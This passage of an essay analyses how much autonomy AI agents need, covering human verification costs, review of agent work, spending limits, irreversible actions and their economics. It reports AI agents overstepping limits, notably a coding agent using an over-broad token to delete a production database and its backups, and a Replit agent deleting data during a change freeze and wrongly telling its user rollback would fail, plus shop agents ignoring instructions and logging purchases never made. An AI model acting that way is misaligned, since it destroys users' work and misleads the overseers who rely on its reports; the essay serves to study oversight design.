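Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that human checking will become the main limit on what the economy gains from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

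Companies can safely automate tasks that are cheap to automate and cheap to verify. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, produced results that people could check in seconds. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are dangerous to automate. A company may still profit from automating them, because it keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output then rises, even though some of it isn't what anyone wanted.

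They also expect the supply of good human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and companies are automating those entry-level tasks. Using AI to check AI could make the problem worse, because the two systems may share blind spots and give people false confidence.

The argument is weakest where machines can check results reliably. Lean verified OpenAI's 88-hour proof without a mathematician reading every step, so the proof was easier to check as well as to produce. Most work has no equally exact standard of correctness. The company that He and colleagues studied is closer to the typical case because it relied on AI reviewers, and it saw no rise in reversed changes. But Catalini and colleagues predict hidden problems that build up slowly, which a count of reversed changes would probably miss.

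### Reviewing an agent's work afterwards

Checking only the finished result saves the most attention, as long as the reviewer notices what went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies of twelve people each (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser and shows the user its plan, actions and screenshots.

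In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. One participant believed a log entry showing three items in the shopping cart when there were two. Participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but they found its record long and repetitive.

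The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that lists the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than users of the old interface were. With only twelve people, the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

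Faster review lowers f, which raises the maximum speed-up, even if people still miss the same errors. But missed errors make review less valuable than the delegation-cost model suggests, because the model treats every reviewed action as harmless. If a reviewer catches half of the errors and errors don't spread, review is worthwhile only when the expected harm is more than twice the cost of review.

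An agent's report that it has finished is a poor substitute for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check accepted only 44 percent of it. Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of error, keeping human judgment for the rest, and widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time.

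### How often to check a long job

Checking during a job can stop an agent from building on an early mistake. Suppose each check costs k, the agent makes a serious mistake λ times an hour, and every hour of work after a mistake wastes w. If the checks are t hours apart, a mistake goes unnoticed for about t/2 hours on average. The cost per hour is then roughly

k/t + λwt/2

which is lowest when

t = √(2k/(λw))

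If a check costs $50 in engineer time, the agent makes a serious mistake every 50 hours, and an hour of wasted work costs $20, the best interval between checks is about 16 hours. If the agent is using computers that cost $2,000 an hour, the best interval is about an hour and a half. The interval grows with the square root of the time between mistakes, so an agent that makes mistakes a quarter as often should work only twice as long between checks. The formula assumes that each check finds any mistake and that discarding the work done since then repairs the damage.

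A one-hour cap on unsupervised work would therefore affect some jobs much more than others. It would make no difference to a research summary that takes an agent 20 minutes. Now suppose a job would take either an agent or a person 10 hours, and the result takes two hours to review. Ten checks of five minutes each would add 50 minutes of human time and lower the ceiling from 5 hours of work per hour of human time to about 3.5. A longer limit would help during the day but isn't essential. At night the agent would stop after its first hour unless somebody stayed up to check it, so waking up to finished work requires a longer limit.

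Even the search for the Navier–Stokes proof might still have worked with hourly human checks. Paying a few people to look at summaries 88 times would have cost little compared with the millions of dollars spent on computing.

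## Which benefits need control of money, computing power or equipment?

OpenAI's staff made most of the spending decisions in the Navier–Stokes project. An AI that runs a shop or a laboratory has to make more of these itself, and the benefit may depend on how many decisions people leave to it.

### Using, dividing and acquiring

An AI can have three levels of control over a resource. At the lowest, it may use only what somebody has assigned to a particular job. At the second, a person sets a fixed budget and the AI decides what to spend it on. At the highest, the AI may acquire more, for example by keeping what it earns, borrowing, finding investors or renting extra computers.

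Most of the benefits in earlier sections require an AI only to use resources, not to control them. A hurricane forecast takes a minute on one chip, an insulin pump draws on a cartridge that the patient filled, and Waymo's software drives a car that the company bought. The agent booking a flight to Lisbon has a little control over money if the traveller sets a maximum price and lets it pick the airline. The Navier–Stokes agents controlled resources on a much larger scale. The search would have been far slower if staff had assigned a line of attack to each of the 10,000 agents.

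In a business, dividing up a budget can become a way of acquiring more money, because sales refill the budget. An AI that runs a shop and may spend its takings will have more to spend next month if the shop does well, even if nobody raises the AI's allowance.

### An AI shopkeeper in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an AI's ability to manage a budget. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that ran the project with Anthropic, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes two limits from the agent's instructions: it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it should not order far more than the vending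 machine could hold. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the agent's tools and limits as the project went on.

Claudius lost money through bad decisions, and a bigger budget could have increased its losses. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one, announced that it would stop, and started again within days. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then sold at a loss.

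In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then rarely had a week with a loss. Claudius still had no access to a payment system, so a person had to confirm each purchase. The shop could therefore make money without the AI being able to pay for things itself, although the profit figures don't seem to include the cost of the human helpers' time.

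Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from the sales involved. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved nearly 90 percent of them overall. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of this agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. The company credits the required research with much more of the improvement. The changes overlapped, and customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed.

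That last point matters because the shop did badly when people tried hard to manipulate it. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Promises that cost more than purchases

An agent can lose money without spending any. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines. They had more than $14,000 in total sales, but none had made a meaningful profit, despite regular human intervention. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, in effect taking out a loan on terrible terms, and welcomed the "massive capital" this would bring. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It then calculated that filling its orders would cost about $493,000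 and bring in $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and cancelled the orders.

A cap on payments would not have prevented this, because the money was coming in. It also would not have prevented a contract for 400 pounds of onions that Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign, under which the shop would pay the difference if the price rose. A staff member stopped them by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A limit on what an agent may commit has to cover debts and promises as well as purchases.

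### Larger shops in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two bigger businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna, the agent in San Francisco, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* gives the budget and reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) describes how Mona, the agent in Stockholm, arranged the café's electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

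| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Luna, on Claude | Mona, on Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | A little over $21,000 |
| First weeks | $13,000 lost | $5,700 in sales, less than $5,000 of the budget left |
| Later in 2026 | $60,000 left in September | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days in November |

The early figures come from The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), which notes that much of the café's money went on one-time setup costs. The September figure comes from SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot. SFGate also found that Luna's revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the café's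 takings. Those takings also had to cover the baristas and the coffee.

Many of the mistakes were failures of memory or common sense. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that once an old order drops out of the text the model can take in at one time, Mona has no memory of placing it.

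Luna's control of its staff is weaker than its title suggests. In August it recommended dismissing a worker, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna acted after somebody reminded it of an attendance policy it had written itself. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. SFGate's reporter described the human role in Luna's decisions as rubber-stamping, and one of the clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

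Both businesses had too few customers and still had cash left, so a lack of power to raise money was not why they failed to make a profit. Many new cafés with human managers lose money too, and Andon Labs has no comparable human-run shop, so these results are weak evidence about whether an AI manages worse than a person. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubts that humans could run vending machines much better than AI, but finds shops and cafés messier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent requests to one of the company's agents at once. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything the night before the deadline.

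A shop can run without a human manager only if an AI can decide how to divide the budget, because a person who chose every order and price would be the manager. A person could still confirm the AI's purchases, which is much less work than choosing them.

### A laboratory that an AI directs

Experiments use equipment time and materials, so an AI that chooses experiments also decides how to allocate those resources. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes, and the cost of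 producing the test protein fell to 40 percent below the previous best.

People chose the goal and the protein, prepared the reagents, loaded the machines and oversaw the work. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. GPT-5 chose which recipes to test. That decision would have been the hardest for people to keep for themselves, because a round contained about 6,000 recipes on average. A scientist who spent one minute approving each recipe would have needed 100 hours per round. Approving each round as a whole would have taken only six decisions.

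The 40 percent figure compares the result with earlier published work, not with what human scientists or ordinary optimisation software would have achieved with the same 36,000 tests. Some of the gain may come from the size of the budget, regardless of who allocated it.

The project did not require an AI that could acquire equipment. If an experiment needed an instrument the laboratory lacked, a person could approve the purchase in an afternoon, and delivery and installation would usually take far longer.

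### Better experiments or more computing power?

AI research offers a cleaner comparison because researchers can hold the computing budget fixed. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, uses eight research tasks to measure how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model acts as the researcher, and a separate coding agent writes and runs the programs, so a model can't score well just by being a good programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same budgets as the models.

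With 40 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, so the experts would have needed about 92 hours to match it. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

Part of this advantage comes from what the benchmark leaves out. The tasks are easy to verify, and the models have improved mostly by tuning existing methods rather than finding new ideas. People also chose the problems, and picking the right problem may matter more than picking the right experiment. METR (2026) raises a similar concern about AI research benchmarks in general, which is that an agent may do well on textbook problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies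 use.

*TasteVal* nevertheless isolates the value of dividing a budget well. *TastyBench*, an earlier project, calls this skill a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same machines. An AI that chose the experiments would keep the whole measured gain even if it could never exceed the 40-hour budget, but the gain would disappear if a person had to choose every experiment.

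Companies are also spending much more on AI labour. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. In November OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The two figures may be based on different prices, so the real increase could be smaller than fourfold.

The $2,400 pays mainly for the agents' own thinking and coding, while *TasteVal*'s 40 hours are for running experiments. A researcher who starts fifty agents on fifty jobs has made the spending decision, so the larger bill doesn't show that agents control more money. Over the same months the agents completed more research tasks unaided, but the models had also improved, so how much of the gain came from spending more can't be determined from the published figures.

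The two sources of progress multiply. If Claude Opus 5.5 kept its 2.3-fold advantage with four times the computing budget, the result would equal what the experts could achieve with 9.2 times their original budget. Only the 2.3-fold advantage requires the AI to have any discretion, since people can supply the fourfold increase themselves. No one knows whether the advantage holds at the scale of a leading laboratory's experiments, which may use thousands of chips at once.

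### How limits work and what they cost

Andon Labs' agents often gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, so a limit is more reliable when a bank or other outside system enforces it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International that lets agents move money only under set permissions. Such products are new, and Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference warned that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software that acts as the customer.

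The simplest spending limit caps each payment. It needs a second cap on the total over a day or a month, since an agent with a $100 limit per payment could otherwise make fifty payments of $99. Both caps block good purchases along with bad ones. Suppose an agent finds ten purchases a month that cost more than $500 each. Eight would earn $60 each and two would lose $400 each. With no limit, the business loses $320 a month on these purchases. With a firm limit of $500 per payment, it loses nothing but gives up the $480 that the good ones would have earned.

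If a manager reviews all ten at $20 each and catches both bad ones, the business is $280 better off. Review above a threshold beats both alternatives here, but only while the manager's time is cheap and their judgment is good. At $50 each, the reviews would use up the whole gain.

Some products make a person approve every payment. AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026) describes one that prepares bills and chases invoices, but moves money only when somebody with approval rights signs in and confirms. Typing "yes" into a chat with the agent has no effect, so the agent can't mistake a casual remark or a stranger's message for permission. For a business with a few dozen bills a month, approving payments this way takes a few minutes a day and occasionally makes one late.

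Quotas limit a quantity, such as chip-hours per week or slots on a laboratory instrument, instead of a sum of money. They stop one agent from crowding out other users, but they also limit how large an experiment it can run without interruption. An agent with 40 chip-hours a week can run forty small experiments, but it can't run one that needs 60 chip-hours without pausing until the next week. If unused hours expire, it also has a reason to use them on experiments of little value. Letting an agent save a few weeks' allowance solves both problems but increases the possible loss in any one week.

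An expiring credential is a password or digital key that stops working after a set time. Combined with a limit on the rate of spending, it gives a firm ceiling:

largest possible loss = spending limit per hour × hours until the credential expires

If an agent can spend up to $50 an hour and its key expires after eight hours, it can lose at most $400 before somebody has to renew the key, even if an attacker takes it over. Without an expiry date, a forgotten agent could keep spending for months. But if a simulation needs nine hours and the key lasts eight, the agent may lose the whole run. A sensible operator therefore makes the key last somewhat longer than the expected job and has the agent save its progress.

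These limits work best on payments and machines. They do little to prevent the onion contract or the $50,000 of store credit, unless the agent also lacks the power to make binding promises. They also don't control how an agent uses staff time. When a colleague told Claudius about shoplifting, it tried to hire the colleague as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. A human had to point out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

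### The case for letting an AI acquire more

A business can't grow very far if it can never spend more than its initial budget. Suppose an AI starts with $10,000 and earns 10 percent a month. If it hands over its profits each month, the original money and the profits total $34,000 after two years. If it reinvests everything, the total is about $98,000. An AI that could also borrow or attract investors might grow the business faster still. On this argument, an AI with a fixed budget can run a kiosk well but can't expand it into a chain.

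A person can instead approve each increase. In the same example, if profits sit idle until a person releases them for reinvestment every three months, the business reaches about $82,000, and the person makes eight decisions in two years. With one decision a year, it reaches only $48,000.

| Who decides on reinvestment | Value after two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody, the budget stays at $10,000 | $34,000 |
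| A person, once a year | $48,000 |
| A person, every three months | $82,000 |
| The AI, every month | $98,000 |

The power to acquire therefore helps a growing business, but it isn't required if approvals come often enough. The higher the rate of return, the more often approvals are needed. A café that earns 10 percent a year loses almost nothing by waiting three months for a decision, while a trading program that could double its money in a week would lose a great deal. However, a claim of such high returns is a good reason for a person to check it.

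There is also a reason to keep the decision with people even when this slows growth. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* treats the boundary between AI agents and the human economy as a set of gates, with separate gates for finance, paid work, and scarce resources such as energy and computing power. Donnat argues that the danger of opening one gate depends on which others are open. An agent with a bank account but no income can only spend what somebody gave it. An agent that can earn money, hold it and rent computers can use its earnings to run more copies of itself, which can then earn more. Some models of economic growth rely on this loop to produce their fastest growth. A person who has to approve each increase in computing power can interrupt the loop without closing the agent's bank account or stopping its work.

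The agents in Andon Labs' report showed little sign of exploiting such a loop. They sought new customers and markets, which is part of running a shop, but Andon Labs found no case in which an agent resisted maintenance or shutdown. These were 2025 models that couldn't reliably sell soft drinks at a profit, so their behavior is weak evidence about how more capable models would act. Anthropic notes that more intelligent and autonomous AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

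Approval becomes harder to sustain as the number of businesses grows. If an investor owns a thousand AI-run shops and each asks for more money every three months, the investor receives about 16 requests per working day. At half an hour each, reviewing them is a full-time job for one person, which is a small expense for a thousand shops. If the shops asked monthly, the same person would have ten minutes for each request and would probably start to approve whatever the agents recommended.

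## Which benefits need actions that cannot be undone?

An AI can often return a mistaken purchase, but many benefits depend on actions that cannot be undone. A surgeon has to cut, a builder has to pour concrete, and a newspaper has to publish. In much of this work, though, the AI can do everything that leads up to the permanent step, and a person can then spend a few minutes deciding whether to take it.

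### The cost of going back

Given enough money and time, people can reverse at least part of most actions. A builder can demolish a misplaced wall and put up another. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore classes an agent's action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much. Even a successful reversal leaves some loss, such as the weeks the builder spent on the first wall. A full measure of irreversibility includes the money and time needed to reverse the action, plus any damage that remains afterwards.

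*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: there must be a complete record of how it was before, whoever changed it must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An agent that edits a private file can meet all three conditions if it saves a copy first. An agent that posts a customer's address online fails the third even if it deletes the post an hour later, because someone may have read it.

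### Broken vases and reachable states

Researchers who train agents with rewards need to measure irreversibility as a number so that they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent crossing a room may break a vase that it could walk around, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the omelette. With a penalty of the right size, the agent walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, and breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

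The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to where things would otherwise have been. After it breaks one vase it can't, so it already incurs the maximum penalty, and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all the states that the agent might want to reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline → s) − R(now → s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state s, and R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, so d is 1/2. Breaking both leaves one state within reach, so d is 3/4. Breaking the second vase adds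 less to d than breaking the first, and in a room with a hundred vases the last few would add almost nothing, so the measure still understates very large losses.

A related measure, attainable utility, uses goals instead of states. It averages the change in how well the agent could achieve each of a set of goals, and it counts gains as well as losses, so an agent that picked up a master key would incur a penalty even though it had broken nothing.

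If researchers use the starting state as the baseline for comparison, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. In a simulated restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Agents with the baseline in the formula above left the sushi alone.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in small grid worlds, where a computer can check every state. Nobody can list every possible state of a company, and weighting them all equally would make little sense, because losing a draft memo matters less than losing the customer database. Developers of working agents use rougher methods. Waghmare and Sufi assign each tool to one of five classes, and *POLAR* (2026) computes a graded score from a structured description of how actions relate.

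### The value of waiting

In the 1970s economists worked out how much caution an irreversible decision deserves. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for two periods. A landowner can develop a tract now or later, but can't restore it once she has built on it. If she waits, she finds out what the land is worth in its natural state before she chooses. Leaving aside what the delay itself costs, the value of waiting is

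the average value of the best choice in each case − the value of the best choice on average.

This is never negative, because a person who knows which case holds can do at least as well as one who has to guess.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a set of old records. There is an 80 percent chance that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them gains 10. If someone does need them, deleting them loses 30. Deleting them now is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. An operator who first finds out whether anyone needs the records deletes them only if nobody does, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting therefore adds 6, before subtracting any loss from the delay. If the delay loses 1, the operator ends up with 7 on average.

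If a backup reduces the loss from a mistake to 2, deleting the records at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2, or 7.6. It is then no longer worth losing 1 by waiting.

| | A mistake costs 30 | A mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 2 | 7.6 |
| Wait at a cost of 1 and learn which case holds | 7 | 7 |
| Wait at a cost of 1, learn nothing, then act | 1 | 6.6 |
| Waiting stops paying when it costs more than | 6 | 0.4 |

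The backup is worth 5.6 to an operator who would otherwise have acted at once, but only 0.6 to one who would have waited. It also removes most of the reason to involve a person.

Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. If a manager leaves an agent's request in the inbox for a day and then approves it unread, the delay does some harm and prevents no mistakes. This case is in the third row of the table.

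Delay can also do permanent harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. The same chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where the value of waiting affected the decision much less than the estimate of what the forest was worth. An operator may likewise gain more from a good estimate of how much harm a mistake would do than from an exact calculation of how long to wait.

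### What 0.8 percent of tool calls means

A cap on irreversible actions could remove much of an agent's benefit even if it rarely takes such actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' calls are irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as an example. An agent that makes 124 other calls before sending each reply would match that percentage, but if it couldn't send the reply, no customer would get an answer.

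The same figure would result if each job took 25 calls and only one job in five ended with an email. Anthropic's data can't distinguish between these cases. The sample also overrepresents jobs with many calls, such as programming with repeated file edits, which probably lowers the share.

The percentage is an equally poor guide to harm. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the damage of sending someone another customer's medical records. Claude also judged each call in isolation, and the call may not show whether a backup exists, which affects whether a deletion can be reversed.

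Counting tools gives a very different figure. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools, or 21 percent, in their least reversible class, but these labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much human attention a cap would take. Waghmare and Sufi examined 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent did ordinary simulated tasks and nobody attacked it. If the agent had needed permission for any action it couldn't fully undo, and for web requests that might leak data it had read, a person would have had to approve 1,904 actions, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing would have required 1,895 approvals, so grading actions by reversibility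 didn't reduce the number of approvals. But it did improve security. In 29 other runs where an attack succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable, the reversibility rule would have paused the agent at that action every time, while the simpler rule would have done so 18 times.

All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a real refusal would have changed what the agent did next. Even so, 1.6 approvals per task is a noticeable burden for anyone who wants the work done without their attention.

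### Leaving the last step to a person

Having a person take the irreversible step often adds little delay, because preparation takes most of the time. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which always pause the work for a person at a fixed step, from escalation, which relies on the agent to stop and bring in a person when it is unsure. A checkpoint suits an irreversible step better because the step is known in advance, and an agent that has overlooked a problem has no reason to escalate.

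An agent usually doesn't need the power to publish its own work. If it spends days researching and drafting a report, an editor can read the report in an hour and publish it. The editor may miss errors, but letting the agent publish directly would not prevent them either. A news service that publishes earthquake alerts within seconds is an exception, because an editor could not review them in time.

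Human approval costs more, relative to the amount paid, for small payments than for large ones. If a finance officer earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to check an invoice, the check costs $10. That is 0.005 percent of a $200,000 payment but half of a $20 one, so it makes sense for people to approve only the large payments.

In construction, a two-week review of an AI's design adds about 3 percent to the length of an 18-month project. Builders also commit in stages. An engineer can approve the foundations before the upper floors are fully designed, so what the crew learns about the soil can still change the rest of the building. This gives builders some of the benefit of waiting without stopping the work.

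Preparation can still cause harm. An agent that asks five builders for bids has told five companies about the project, and it can't take that information back. An operator who wants to keep a plan secret has to have a human decide before the agent contacts anyone about it.

In all these examples, the benefit depends on an irreversible action, but a person can take that action. Letting the AI take it may help but isn't necessary.

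### When preparation and commitment happen together

Surgery is harder to divide. A surgeon can plan an operation from scans, and the patient can consent days before. But during the operation, the surgeon learns what the tissue is like partly by cutting it, so the same movement can both provide information and have a permanent effect. If an artery tears, the patient loses blood while people decide what to do.

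Whether the AI has to act alone depends on the benefit people want. If a surgeon is in the room, an AI can provide much of its value by planning the operation or steadying the instruments while the surgeon decides where to cut. If people want surgery on a ship or in a remote village that has no surgeon and only a slow or unreliable connection to one, the AI must be able to take irreversible actions itself.

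Some emergencies have the same structure. Suppose a reservoir is rising quickly and its operators can open a spillway, which would flood the farmland below. As with the deleted records, opening it gains 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 30. If the operators can learn which case holds by waiting half an hour, but the extra strain on the dam would mean a loss of 10, they should open the spillway at once. They will flood the farms unnecessarily one time in five, but waiting would be worse on average.

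This argument supports giving the decision to whoever can make a good one soonest, which may be a person. It supports using an AI only when people would be too slow or too often wrong, as with insulin dosing at night and emergency braking. Much of emergency response leaves more time. For example, officials usually have hours to order an evacuation before a hurricane, so an AI can prepare the order and leave the decision to them.

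### Promises that nobody can withdraw

Some actions are valuable because nobody can undo them. Suppose a manufacturer must spend $50,000 on a mould before it can make a buyer's parts. It won't start if the buyer can cancel next week for free. A purchasing agent that is allowed to make only cancellable commitments can't get the parts made.

A person can sign this contract in a few minutes, so the benefit doesn't require the AI to have the power to sign it. That power matters more when deals are small and numerous, or when offers expire quickly. In the Lisbon example, suppose a non-refundable ticket costs €180 and a refundable one €260. An agent that may buy only what it can return pays €80 more for every trip that goes ahead. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average only if the chance of cancelling is more than 80/260, or about 31 percent.

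A binding promise can limit how much the buyer stands to lose. A $50,000 cancellation fee would cover the cost of the manufacturer's mould and cap the buyer's loss from changing its mind. An operator could let an agent sign any contract with a known maximum loss, as long as the maximum losses on all its contracts added up to less than a set total. This rule would have blocked the onion contract that the AI shopkeepers were ready to sign, because the price of onions had no upper limit.

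### Two deleted databases

In April 2026 a programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent was working on a routine task when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to order the deletion. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the task required. Railway, which hosted the database, describes the incident in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

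The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The company had a full backup that was three months old. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion turned out to be reversible, but PocketOS and its customers could not recover the lost time.

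Railway already gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its request through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and very hard to reverse.

Replit's programming agent caused a similar loss in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. An operator who relies on an agent to ask before irreversible steps also relies on it to recognise them, and this agent misjudged whether its own deletion could be undone.

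Neither job required the power to delete live data permanently. Both companies responded by making data harder to delete or deletions easier to reverse, and the agents can still write software.

### Backups, delays and trial runs

A backup limits the loss to whatever has changed since the backup was made. With hourly backups, PocketOS could have lost at most an hour of bookings instead of three months. But a backup only protects the data if the agent cannot delete it. The request that deleted PocketOS's database also appeared to delete its backups, and Railway now delays deleting backups as well.

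Backups can also fail or not cover the kind of deletion that occurred. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish production that had to recut a whole season from raw footage because its backup system had failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and said AI was not the cause. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. A reply said the case was very different because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of the whole storage volume.

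A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to requests from programs too. The delay helps only if someone looks in time. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening, the 48 hours may pass before anyone returns on Monday. The delay can also do harm when deletion is urgent, for example if a customer has accidentally uploaded other people's private data.

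Trial runs let people see an action's effects before they become real. Railway can list an agent's proposed changes for the user to review, and none takes effect until the user accepts it. Replit separated development databases from live ones so that an agent can experiment on data nobody depends on.

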